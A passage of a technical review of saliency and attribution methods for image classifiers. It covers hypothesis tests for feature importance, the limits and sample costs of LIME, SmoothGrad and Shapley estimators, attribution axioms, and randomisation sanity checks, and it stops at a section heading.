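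They did not use the usual null hypothesis, that the output is independent of the region given the rest of the image, because it would always be false. A network's output is a deterministic function of its input, so almost any change to a pixel changes the output a little.

Their Interpretability Randomization Test (IRT) refills the region K times and runs the model on each copy. If t is the output on the real image and t₁, …, t_K are the outputs on the copies, the p-value is

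$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{k:t_k\ge t\}}{K+1}.$$

After testing N regions, the analyst uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to sort the p-values, find the largest i for which the i-th smallest is at most iα/N, and report the i regions with the smallest p-values. This keeps the false discovery rate below α if the tests are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence.

With K refills per pixel, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1). Reporting just one of 784 pixels at a false discovery rate of 20% requires a p-value of at most 0.2/784, so K must be at least 3,919. Testing all 784 pixels then takes about 3.1 million refills and model evaluations. If 100 pixels have the smallest possible p-value, 39 refills per pixel are enough, or about 31,000 in total.

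The One-Shot Feature Test (OSFT) refills each region only once and records how far the output falls. For a region that satisfies the null hypothesis with equality, a fall and a rise of the same size are equally likely, so the number of large rises estimates the number of false reports among the large falls. The test reports every fall of at least z*, where z* is the smallest value for which

$$\frac{1+\text{number of rises of at least }z^*}{\text{number of falls of at least }z^*}\le\alpha.$$

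At α = 0.2, the test has to report at least five regions or none. Burns and colleagues compared the two tests on synthetic data whose important features they knew, with a target false discovery rate of 0.2. They used two models, a sum of thresholded pairs of features and a neural network. The table gives the one-sided results.

| Features and model | IRT: false discovery rate | IRT: important features found | OSFT: false discovery rate | OSFT: important features found |
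|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, thresholded pairs | 0.002 | 39% | 0.006 | 84% |
| Independent, neural network | 0.139 | 98% | 0.212 | 96% |
| Correlated, thresholded pairs | 0.000 | 0% | 0.073 | 3% |
| Correlated, neural network | 0.129 | 72% | 0.142 | 61% |

Only one rate exceeds the target, and only slightly. Meeting the target guarantees little, though, because a test can do so by reporting almost nothing, as both tests did in the third row. In most comparisons, both tests matched or outperformed methods such as LIME and SHAP, even though Burns and colleagues gave those methods the best possible cut-off at each false discovery rate.

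Burns and colleagues also applied the OSFT to 50 ImageNet images, using Inception v3 as the classifier and an inpainting network for the refills. The test reported 72 of 222 hand-drawn patches and 50 of 169 automatically selected patches as important. The nominal false discovery rate, α, was 20%, but the theory does not guarantee this rate because the proof requires the changes in output to be independent, and all the changes for one image share the same original output. For pooled images, they prove only that the rate is at most Nα, where N is the largest number of patches in any image. With 222 patches in 50 images, at least one image has five or more, so this bound is at least 100% and guarantees nothing.

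The result also depends on the quality of the refill. In a photograph of an airship, replacing the airship lowered the class probability from 0.97 to 0.05. The test also reported a patch of empty sky, whose refill looked unrealistic and lowered the probability to 0.81. When Burns and colleagues shifted the automatically selected boxes diagonally by one pixel, the sets of reported boxes had an average intersection over union of 75%.

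Importance in this sense also differs from sensitivity. Suppose the output equals the brightness of one pixel, and that pixel has the average brightness of its refills. The output's slope with respect to the pixel is 1, but half of the refills are brighter, so the p-value is about 0.5. The p-value is small only when the region's actual content raises the output unusually far, and ordinary content does not, even if the model relies on that region.

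### Redundant and correlated features

Burns and colleagues refill one region at a time and leave the rest of the image in place, so their test can miss features that duplicate each other. For the function max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), replacing either feature alone with a lower value leaves the output at 1, so the test detects neither. *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) allows other features to be absent during the test. For a feature j and a set C of other features, let X̃_C be an input that keeps the observed values in C and draws the rest from their conditional distribution. The null hypothesis is that f(X̃_{C∪{j}}) and f(X̃_C) have the same distribution, meaning that revealing feature j makes no difference when only C is known.

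The procedure draws L inputs that keep both C and j, and summarises the model's outputs, for example by their mean. It then repeats this K times keeping only C, and computes the p-value from the share of these K summaries that are at least as large as the first. Each test takes L(K + 1) model evaluations. Teneggi and colleagues prove that the p-value is valid if the analyst can sample from the conditional distribution of the data.

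The difference between the two expected outputs, c, is one of the terms that the Shapley value averages. With L = 1 and a large K, Teneggi and colleagues show that the expected p-value is at most 1 − c, and at least c² if c is negative. At a level of 0.05, we can therefore expect rejection if c is above 0.95, but not if it is below −0.22. Values in between don't tell us whether to expect rejection, and they are most of what an analyst will see if the model's output lies between 0 and 1.

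The whole Shapley value is linked to the hypothesis that feature j makes no difference for any set C. Teneggi and colleagues test this hypothesis by doubling the weighted average of the p-values over all sets C. The bound guarantees an expected p-value below 0.05 only if the Shapley value is at least 0.975. All the Shapley values add up to at most 1, so no more than one feature can reach that level unless others have large negative values. A Shapley value close to 1 can also show that every individual null hypothesis is likely to fail, but with 20 features it must be within about 0.0000005 of 1 for that bound to be informative.

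Their experiment on blood smears shows the redundancy problem. A network detects an infectious type of cell, and the features are the four quadrants of the image. In one image with a single infected cell, its quadrant had a Shapley value near 1, and all eight tests rejected. In another, two quadrants contained infected cells, and each had a Shapley value near 0.5. For one of these quadrants, the tests rejected in the four cases where the other infected quadrant was hidden, but not in the four where it was visible. The bound from the Shapley value was too weak to reject the overall hypothesis, which was clearly false. Teneggi and colleagues filled hidden quadrants with an average over the training images rather than conditional samples, so the experiment doesn't meet their theorem's assumptions.

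Each of the n features has 2^(n−1) possible sets C. Testing every set takes only 32 tests when the features are four quadrants, but it is impossible when they are individual pixels.

Conditional sampling creates another problem when features are correlated. In the earlier example of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, where the two features are always equal, revealing x₂ also reveals x₁ and so changes the distribution of the output. The null hypothesis of SHAP-XRT is therefore false for x₂, and reporting x₂ counts as a correct discovery even though the model does not use it. The tests of Burns and colleagues can never detect x₁, the only feature the model uses, because conditional refills of x₁ always reproduce its observed value.

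Larger samples do not necessarily produce a more useful list either. Teneggi and colleagues note that if the summary is a mean and L grows without limit, the p-value becomes 1/(K + 1) for every positive contribution, however small. In a trained network, almost every pixel has some effect, so a sufficiently powerful test of this kind of null hypothesis would report a large part of the image. Few of the reported pixels would be false discoveries, because few pixels have no effect. A more useful null hypothesis would be that the effect is smaller than some amount the user cares about.

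### p-values for regions that the map selects

Testing a region is harder when the same data were used to choose it. Burns and colleagues chose their patches by eye or with an object detector, partly to keep the number of tests small. Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, object that this creates selection bias, because a region chosen for being striking tends to look significant even if the null hypothesis is true. Correcting for every region that could have been chosen is too strict. An image of 64 pixels has 2^64 possible regions, so dividing a significance level of 0.05 among them leaves about 3 × 10^(−21) for each.

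Miwa and colleagues use selective inference, which corrects for the selection directly. They treat an image as an unknown signal plus independent normal noise of known variance, and compare it with a reference image, such as a scan of a healthy brain. A saliency method picks the region where its scores exceed a threshold. The main null hypothesis is that the average signal in that region is the same in both images. A second version is that the signals are equal at every pixel of the region.

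To compute the p-value for the average, the procedure varies only the difference between the two regional averages, keeping the images otherwise fixed. It runs the network along this line of altered images and finds every stretch where the saliency method picks the same region. It then compares the observed difference with a normal distribution restricted to those stretches. The search is exact for convolutional networks made of piecewise linear operations such as ReLU units and max-pooling.

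In simulations with 1,000 pairs of pure-noise images at each of four sizes, from 64 to 4,096 pixels, the method kept the false positive rate at the 5% level, while a test that ignored the selection did not. On a brain scan without a tumour, the uncorrected p-value for the averages rounded to 0.00 and the corrected p-value was 0.78. On a scan with a tumour, the corrected p-value was 0.0002.

The search along the line can take many runs of the network. A faster version searches only the stretch around the observed image that satisfies extra conditions, but this makes real differences harder to detect. *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2023) drops the extra conditions and computes upper and lower bounds on the p-value as the search proceeds. The search can stop once the upper bound falls below 0.05 or the lower bound reaches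 0.05.

However, the null hypothesis of Miwa and colleagues concerns the brightness of pixels, not the network's dependence on them. Suppose a network diagnoses tumours entirely from a hospital's label in the corner of the scan, and the saliency map marks the label. If the reference scan has the same label, the null hypothesis is true, and a significant result would count as a false positive even though the map correctly shows what the network uses. If a faulty saliency method marked a tumour that the network ignores, the difference in brightness could give a very small p-value.

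## LIME, SmoothGrad and Shapley estimates judged by the same criterion

LIME and Shapley sampling converge to limits with explicit formulas, and SmoothGrad usually converges to the LEG. Luo and colleagues claim that no method they surveyed has a clear estimand, so Shapley values are not the only counterexample. These methods differ more in what they converge to and how many model evaluations they need than in whether they have a clear estimand.

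### How LIME scores an image

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, scores regions of an image and not single pixels. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe its default version. LIME divides the image into d superpixels, small patches of similar colour, often about 100 of them. To make a perturbed image, it tosses a fair coin for each superpixel and, on tails, replaces the superpixel with its average colour. It runs the classifier on n such images, 1,000 by default, and fits a linear function to the outputs yᵢ by minimising

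$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\left(y_i-\beta_0-\beta^{\top}z_i\right)^2+\lambda\|\beta\|_2^2.$$

Here zᵢ records which superpixels are on (1) or off (0), and the weight πᵢ is larger when fewer superpixels are off. The penalty λ is 1 by default and has little effect when n is much larger than d. The user usually sees the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

### The limit of LIME

Garreau and Mardaoui prove that, for a bounded output and no penalty, the coefficients converge to a fixed vector as n grows, and they give a formula for it. If all the weights are equal, it reduces to

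$$\beta_j=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\mid z_j=1\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\mid z_j=0\right].$$

This is the average change in output when superpixel j is added and each of the others is included or left out by coin toss. The first term is the quantity RISE estimates, so RISE and LIME rank the superpixels identically in the limit if they use the same coin-toss masks.

The default weights are close enough to equal for this formula to be a fair guide. They depend on a bandwidth ν, set to 0.25, and on the cosine distance between z and a vector of ones. With 100 superpixels, about 96% of perturbed images have between 40 and 60 missing, and their weights range only from 0.67 to 0.34. So although the "L" in LIME stands for "local", the method describes the classifier's behaviour on images with about half their content removed.

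A formula for the limit also lets us check whether the limit is sensible. Garreau and Mardaoui try a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a shape is lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape is spread over k superpixels and switching off any one of them breaks it, their coefficients each converge to 1/2^(k−1). Five runs of LIME on an MNIST digit agreed with this. For k = 10 the limit is about 0.002, although the detector needs all ten superpixels. With 1,000 perturbed images, the standard error is also about 0.002, because only about one image in 1,000 contains the whole shape. Each of these ten superpixels has a Shapley value of 0.1.

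The limit is also zero for any superpixel of uniform colour, because replacing it with its average colour changes nothing. To test whether a classifier relies on a patch of plain blue sky, a user has to choose a different replacement.

### A coefficient that changes sign

Theoretical work on LIME began with tabular data. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a version that divides each feature's range into quartiles and records whether a perturbed value falls in the same quartile as the input. They prove that, for a linear function, the coefficient of a feature with slope *a* converges to a constant multiple of *a*, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n. They call this good news because the coefficients are proportional to the partial derivatives, but warn that the constant can be zero for some bandwidths.

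Their formula also allows a negative constant. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in the training data, and its value in the input is 0.5, which lies in the quartile from 0 to 0.67.

| Bandwidth ν | Limit of the coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.11a |
| 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.13a |
| Very large | 0.43a |

At ν = 0.5, the feature's weighted average is 0.35 for samples inside the quartile and 0.46 for those outside it. LIME therefore gives a negative score to a feature that raises the output, and drawing more samples makes the wrong sign more certain.

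This reversal depends on Garreau and von Luxburg's definition of the weights, which decrease with distance in the original features. The default implementation bases the weights on distance between the on/off indicators instead. With those weights, the limit for a linear function of independent features does not depend on the bandwidth.

Several papers extend these results. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) covers nonlinear functions, such as decision trees, and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) gives a closed form for text. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) derives approximate limits for an attention-based text classifier and reports a very good match with LIME at its default settings.

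### How many evaluations LIME needs

Garreau and Mardaoui also bound the error for finite n. For an output between 0 and 1, an error below ε with probability 1 − η takes a number of evaluations of order

$$\frac{d^7\,e^{4/\nu^2}}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{8d}{\eta}.$$

With 100 superpixels, ν = 0.25, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.05, this is about 6 × 10^44, ignoring numerical constants. The paper acknowledges that the bound is poor for large d or small ν. A direct calculation is far more favourable. With equal weights and n well above d, each coefficient has a standard error of at most about 1/√n, so the root-mean-square error over the whole vector of 100 coefficients is at most about 0.1 at n = 10,000.

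At the default n of 1,000, the standard error can be as large as 0.03 per coefficient, which is enough to reorder the top five. If the fifth and sixth coefficients differ by 0.02, separating them by two standard errors can take 20,000 evaluations. If they are equal in the limit, their order stays random at every sample size, even though both estimates are consistent. Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Invariant Explanations*, point out that raising n can also cost money, since owners of cloud models may charge for each query.

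One remedy is to choose n from the data. According to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a variant called S-LIME estimates how many samples are needed for more stable explanations. This can reduce the variance to an acceptable level, but the estimate may still converge to an unsuitable limit.

In *Glime*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) argue that LIME is unstable because most of its samples have tiny weights, so the penalty dominates the fit and pulls the coefficients towards zero. Their method, GLIME-Binomial, builds the weights into the sampling. It keeps each superpixel with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), where σ is the bandwidth, and weights all samples equally. Both methods have the same limit, but the paper's sample-size bound for LIME contains a factor that grows exponentially with d, and the bound for GLIME-Binomial does not.

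Tan and colleagues conclude that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster than LIME. However, their theorems give only sufficient sample sizes, so they don't prove that LIME needs the larger number. The main text and the appendix also give different numbers for LIME, with factors of 2^(8d) and 2^(4d). The argument about tiny weights also depends on how distance is measured. Tan and colleagues use the number of missing superpixels, so at σ = 0.25 an image with 10 of 20 superpixels missing has a weight of about 10^(−70). Under the cosine distance that Garreau and Mardaoui describe as the default, the same image has a weight of 0.50.

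Some of the reported gain in stability may also be meaningless. At σ = 0.25, the formula for GLIME-Binomial removes each superpixel with a probability of about one in nine million. For an image with 40 superpixels, 1,024 samples then have less than a 0.5% chance of including an altered image. A regression on identical copies of the original gives every superpixel the same coefficient, so the result is perfectly stable but doesn't show which superpixels matter. The overlap between the top 20 superpixels in repeated runs (1 means identical lists) was 0.998 at σ = 0.25 but 0.77 at σ = 0.5, where the method does remove superpixels.

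### SmoothGrad and Stein's identity

SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image with random noise added, computes the gradient for each by backpropagation, and averages the gradients. Luo and colleagues note that its estimand equals the LEG if the function is linear near the image. If the noise is normally distributed, the two are also equal for most non-linear functions.

The proof is a single integration by parts, known as Stein's identity. Let the noise z be normal with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and let φ be its density. The gradient of φ is −Σ⁻¹zφ(z), so

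$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla f(x_0+z)\right]=\int\nabla f(x_0+z)\,\varphi(z)\,dz=-\int f(x_0+z)\,\nabla\varphi(z)\,dz=\Sigma^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\left[z\,f(x_0+z)\right].$$

Since z has mean zero, subtracting f(x₀) inside the last expectation doesn't change its value, and this gives the formula for the LEG. The derivation also works for correlated noise, including the scheme that Luo and colleagues recommend. It agrees with the earlier cubic example, where the derivative of x³ − x at a noisy copy of 0 is 3z² − 1, which averages 3v − 1.

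Tan and colleagues prove the same result for independent noise in a different way. They fit a linear function to noisy outputs by least squares and show that, with infinitely many samples, its coefficients equal the SmoothGrad average. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* contains the integration by parts for a general noise density.

The identity requires the output times the noise density to vanish far from the image. Under normal noise, this holds for both the logits and the probabilities of ordinary networks. The function also has to be continuous. *Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* assumes only that f is differentiable almost everywhere, which is too weak. For example, a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at x₀ has a gradient of zero everywhere else, so SmoothGrad returns 0, but the function's LEG under noise of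 variance 1 is 0.40. ReLU networks are continuous, but a system that rounds its input before processing it is not.

SmoothGrad is therefore a consistent estimator of the LEG for ordinary networks, provided the user averages signed gradients. Taking absolute values before averaging changes the estimand. For the cubic at v = 1/3, the signed average converges to 0 and the average absolute derivative converges to 0.97.

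Access to gradients can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. If the output is linear in 784 pixels, a single gradient gives the LEG exactly. The plain average of Luo and colleagues, which uses only outputs, has a relative error of about √(785/n) under independent normal noise, so it needs about 78,500 evaluations to reach 10%. For non-linear functions, SmoothGrad's standard error at a pixel is the standard deviation of that pixel's gradient across the n noisy copies, divided by √n. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024) averages 50 copies, so its standard error is 14% of that standard deviation.

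The comparison reverses for steep functions. Suppose a one-pixel classifier rises from 0 to 1 between −0.01 and 0.01 and is flat elsewhere. Under noise of variance 1, fewer than 1% of the noisy copies land on the slope, where the gradient is 50, and the rest have a gradient of zero. SmoothGrad's variance is about 220 times that of the plain average here, because the plain average uses the classifier's outputs, which differ between the two sides of the slope even when no copy lands on it.

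### Estimating Shapley values by sampling

The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all orders in which the features can be added, so the simplest estimator samples orders at random. For each order, it starts from the baseline, adds the features one at a time, runs the model after each addition, and credits the feature just added with the change in output. Each order gives one sample of every feature's contribution, and the average over m orders is unbiased and, by the law of large numbers, consistent.

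For an output between 0 and 1, each contribution lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded terms, then implies that

$$m\ge\frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{2p}{\delta}$$

orders are enough to keep the errors of all p features below ε with probability 1 − δ. Each order takes p − 1 new evaluations, since every order starts at the baseline and ends at the full input. The table uses ε = δ = 0.05 and a single baseline input.

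| Features | Evaluations for the exact value | Evaluations for random orders | Evaluations if features interact only in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 43,000 | 20 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 102,000 | 40 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 657,000 | 200 |
| 784 | more than 10^200 | 6.5 million | 1,568 |

The exact calculation takes less computation than sampling to this guarantee when there are ten features, but sampling takes much less when there are more, because its computation grows only slightly faster than p. The guarantee covers the worst case, and contributions that vary little between orders need far fewer draws.

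The last column shows how much a structural assumption can reduce the work needed. Suppose the output is a sum of terms that each involve at most two features. In any order, a feature is credited with its own effect plus its interactions with the features added before it. In the reverse order, it is credited with its own effect plus its interactions with the remaining features. The average of the two is exactly the Shapley value, so one order and its reverse are enough.

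If the assumption is false, this shortcut can give badly wrong scores. For the detector that needs all ten superpixels, only the last superpixel added changes the output. Averaging over one order and its reverse therefore gives two superpixels a score of 0.5 each and the other eight 0, when the true value is 0.1 for all ten.

A weaker assumption allows larger interactions as long as there are few of them. If each feature is coded as +1 when present and −1 when absent, any function of the present features is a weighted sum of products of these codes. The products are uncorrelated under coin-toss masks. A product of k features with weight c adds 2c/k to each of those features' Shapley values if k is odd, and nothing if k is even. Finding the few non-zero weights is therefore enough to compute every Shapley value.

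With 100 features there are 166,750 products of up to three. If 20 have non-zero weights and Wainwright's threshold for the lasso carried over to this problem, about 480 evaluations would be enough to find them. That figure is only a guide, because his theorem assumes normally distributed features. The figure also assumes that the output has no other terms, but a trained network will usually have many small ones.

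### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, obtains Shapley values from the same kind of regression as LIME. Tan and colleagues summarise the differences: KernelSHAP has no penalty, and it gives a mask with k of d features present the weight

$$\pi(k)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)}.$$

This weight is infinite for k = 0 and k = d, so the fitted function must match the output exactly at the baseline and at the full input. If the regression uses all 2^d masks, its coefficients are the Shapley values.

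The weights favour masks that are almost empty or almost full. With 100 features, 59% of the finite weight falls on masks with at most 10 or at least 90 features present, and coin tosses almost never produce such masks. The estimator can instead draw a size k with probability proportional to the total weight of masks of that size, then choose a random mask of that size and weight all draws equally. GLIME-Binomial uses the same idea.

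With finitely many masks, the regression is slightly biased because it multiplies the inverse of one random average by another. The bias vanishes as n grows, so KernelSHAP is consistent. An analyst can remove the bias by using the exact covariance of the masks, as the plain LEG estimator does for its noise, but this often increases the variance. For example, if the output is exactly linear in the masks, the ordinary regression has no error once the masks determine its coefficients, while the unbiased version still has sampling error.

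### Deterministic methods

Methods without random draws always return the same map for the same network and image, so their consistency can be judged only against an estimand specified separately. The plain gradient, for example, computes the derivative exactly, but if the estimand is the LEG under noise of a fixed size, more computation does not reduce the gradient's error.

Integrated Gradients is also deterministic, but software has to approximate its integral with a finite number of gradients along the path. The error goes to zero as the number of gradients grows, and this convergence involves no probability.

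Grad-CAM takes the grids of activations from a convolutional layer, usually the last one, as *Smooth Deep Saliency* does. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to the grid's cells, adds the weighted grids, and sets negative totals to zero. In some networks, the later layers only average each grid and take a weighted sum of the averages, so the totals, before negative ones are set to zero, add up to the class score apart from a constant. Grad-CAM then computes each cell's contribution to the score exactly. This estimand is precise, but it gives little information about single pixels because each cell's activation depends on a large area of the image.

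Guided backpropagation changes the chain rule by setting negative gradients to zero at each ReLU unit during the backward pass. Consider the function −max(0, x) at x = 1, where the derivative is −1. One network computes it by multiplying the output of a single ReLU unit by −1. Guided backpropagation blocks the negative gradient and returns 0. Another network computes the same function as max(0, x) − max(0, 2x), and guided backpropagation returns 1, because it blocks only the gradient through the second term. Like layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation therefore cannot be consistent for any quantity that depends only on the function.

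Removing the randomness from a method does not make it more accurate. Tan and colleagues describe DLIME, which fits its linear function to a cluster of training examples near the input rather than to random perturbations of it. Two runs on the same data give the same explanation, but the user cannot draw more points to reduce the error, because the training set fixes their number.

### What is distinctive about the LEG

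Luo and colleagues describe their LEG paper as the first, to their knowledge, that aims to address model-agnostic saliency with statistical consistency. Garreau and von Luxburg had already proved in 2020 that tabular LIME converges, first for linear functions and then, in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, for bounded functions in general. Garreau and Mardaoui published their theorem for images in the same year as the LEG paper. Luo and colleagues chose an estimand and then looked for an estimator, whereas LIME started with a procedure, and the general formula for its limit is so complicated that few users would have chosen it as the quantity to estimate. But Shapley values were also defined before anyone estimated them for a classifier.

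The more unusual contribution is LEG-TV's finite-sample bound, which depends on the number of jumps in the true map and so gets smaller when most of the image is irrelevant. However, the printed proof does not support the claimed rate. The bounds for LIME and GLIME-Binomial depend on the number of superpixels and the bandwidth, and the bound for random orders depends on the number of features, so none of them gets smaller in that case.

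Luo and colleagues measure the benefit of this assumption against the plain average, which is a weak baseline. Ordinary least squares, the regression behind LIME, can use the same perturbations and has the same limit. Its squared error is roughly (1 − R²)n/(n − p) times that of the plain average, where R² is the share of the output's variation that the linear function explains. With the p = 784 patches and n = 6,000 evaluations of their ImageNet experiments and independent noise, an R² of 0.9 would cut the unsquared error to about a third. If the linear function explains almost nothing, that error is about 7% larger than the plain average's. The paper's experiments do not include least squares, so they do not show how much LEG-TV gains over ordinary regression by penalising jumps.

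## Heuristic justifications: axioms, deletion tests and randomisation checks

Most saliency methods have no convergence proof. Their developers justify them by deriving the scores from axioms, pointing out that the maps look sensible, checking that the maps change when random numbers replace the network's weights, or masking the highest-ranked pixels and measuring how far the class score falls. Luo and colleagues had a convergence proof for LEG-TV but still used all of these justifications except the axioms.

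### Completeness and linearity

Write φᵢ(f) for the score that a method gives to feature i of an input x under the model f, and x′ for the baseline. A method is complete if, for every model,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{p}\phi_i(f)=f(x)-f(x'),$$

and linear if, for all models f and g and all numbers a and b,

$$\phi_i(af+bg)=a\,\phi_i(f)+b\,\phi_i(g).$$

If a saliency method is linear, its map for the average of two networks is the average of their maps. The Shapley value, Integrated Gradients, the gradient and the LEG are all linear, but only the first two are complete.

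Axioms can expose specific faults. Sundararajan and colleagues require a feature to get a non-zero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. The gradient breaks this rule wherever the function is flat at the input, and guided backpropagation breaks it too. Completeness also provides a numerical check on Integrated Gradients. If the scores do not add up to f(x) − f(x′), the software has probably used too few points along the path.

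A uniqueness theorem identifies a formula but does not limit the error in estimating it. For the detector that needs all ten superpixels, estimating the Shapley values from one random order gives the last superpixel added a score of 1 and the other nine 0. These scores satisfy completeness exactly, and the procedure is linear if the analyst uses the same order for every model. The true value is 0.1 for each superpixel, so one score is off by 0.9. Averaging over more orders reduces the error, but the scores always add up to 1, so checking completeness cannot show whether the error has fallen.

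Completeness and linearity also allow worthless methods, such as one that credits the whole difference f(x) − f(x′) to the top-left pixel. Conversely, a sound estimator can break an axiom that its estimand satisfies. For example, LEG-TV with a fixed threshold L is not linear, because it returns a flat map for a model whose output varies little but can return a map with jumps when the analyst multiplies that output by ten. A consistent estimator doesn't have to be linear, since it only has to approach a linear quantity in the limit.

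Some reasonable axioms conflict with each other. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) studies Sensitivity-n, which requires the scores of any n features to add up to the fall in output from removing those features. None of the methods it compares has this property for every n unless the model behaves linearly. The function x₁x₂ at (1, 1) shows why. Setting either or both features to 0 lowers the output by 1, so the two scores would each have to be 1 and also sum to 1. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites broader impossibility results of this kind.

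### Maps that match the object

People tend to trust a map that marks the object in a photograph. Localisation tests measure how well maps do this, for example by the share of images in which the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. But the network may not rely on the object. In a photograph of a monarch butterfly, LEG and LEG-TV marked the butterfly and some flowers behind it, which Luo and colleagues took as a hint that the network is biased towards certain backgrounds. If they are right, a test that uses a box around the butterfly would count correctly marked flower pixels as errors.

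A map can also match the object without depending on anything the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses no network at all, and found some of them strikingly similar. They traced the resemblance to convolution, using a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter w over the image, applies a ReLU unit at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

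$$\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl},$$

where a is 1 at positions where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform part of the image, a has the same value everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and the gradient changes with it. This happens even if the filter weights are random.

*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, shows how this can affect a localisation test. SmoothGrad pointed to the diseased spots on leaves more often than Grad-CAM did. The researchers then replaced the weights of the final classifier with random numbers. Over 40 images, the SmoothGrad maps from before and after this change had an average rank correlation of 0.75, against 0.39 for Grad-CAM. The researchers conclude that low-level image structure determines much of the SmoothGrad map, and advise caution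 about its localisation scores.

### The original randomisation checks

Adebayo and colleagues designed two checks for saliency maps. In the parameter check, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the map at each stage with the original. They also randomised single layers while keeping the rest. In the data check, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so a map that explains what a network has learned should look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

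They ran the parameter check on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, randomising it in 17 stages. They ran both checks on smaller networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how similarity between maps was measured. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages and the rank correlation of absolute scores stayed high, but the correlation of signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

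The checks can be stated in terms of estimands. Let M₁ and M₂ be the maps for the trained and the randomised network, and γ₁ and γ₂ the true values of the estimand. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|M_1-\gamma_1\|+\|M_2-\gamma_2\|\;\ge\;\|\gamma_1-\gamma_2\|-\|M_1-M_2\|.$$

If the true values are far apart but the maps are nearly the same, at least one map must be wrong, an error that visual inspection alone can miss. But if the true values are similar, a correct method will produce similar maps and appear to fail. If the maps differ, the inequality implies nothing about their accuracy. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the checks necessary but not sufficient.

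### Failures that are not the method's fault

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, replied to an early version of the work on behalf of Integrated Gradients. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets a score of exactly zero under any network, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation. For two unrelated maps of positive numbers that share a proportion k of zeros, it is approximately

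$$\frac{3k}{3k+(1-k)^2},$$

which is 0.86 for k = 0.5 and 0.98 for k = 0.8. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random, but it levelled off at about 0.4. Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so bright pixels tend to get large scores whatever the weights are. They found an average correlation of 0.424 between two maps made by multiplying the image by random numbers, so a reading of 0.4 is what unrelated gradients produce. With signs kept, the correlation fell to zero.

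False failures also occur because randomising the top layers leaves much of the network intact. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, write the network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers and g is the layers to be randomised. If φ ignores a pixel, the whole network ignores it for every possible g, so the pixel's correct score is low both before and after randomisation. In their example with VGG-16, a lake and some grass stayed irrelevant after randomisation, while the outline of a fish stayed relevant. Networks with skip connections, which copy the output of one layer past the next, change even less. In a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were clearly correlated.

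This suggests another explanation for the result in *FedXCrop*. SmoothGrad with signed gradients converges to the LEG, so its maps may have stayed similar because the two networks had similar LEGs. The correlation was still 0.81 when the classifier and the last block of layers were random, and fell to 0.32 only when earlier layers were also randomised. This pattern fits the explanation of Binder and colleagues, but it would also fit a method that responds to edges, so the check cannot distinguish the two.

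### Noise that passes

The opposite error is more worrying for a statistical estimator. Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity partly with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch and is 1 if they are identical. Binder and colleagues show that a map of pure noise scores almost perfectly on the check, because its expected SSIM with another map is at most

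$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

in absolute value, where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch and C₂ is a small constant. With C₂ = 0.0009 and variances of 0.05, this is 0.009. They conclude that the check should not rank methods, since a noisier method looks more sensitive to the weights.

Sampling error has the same effect. Suppose the exact maps for the trained and the randomised network have a correlation of 0.8, and that half of the variance of each estimated map is sampling error. The estimated maps have a correlation of 0.4. An analyst could therefore make a method look better by using fewer model evaluations, which increases the sampling error. A simple control is to run the method twice on the trained network and use the correlation between those two maps as the baseline instead of 1. In this example, the baseline is 0.5.

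### Revised tests and current practice

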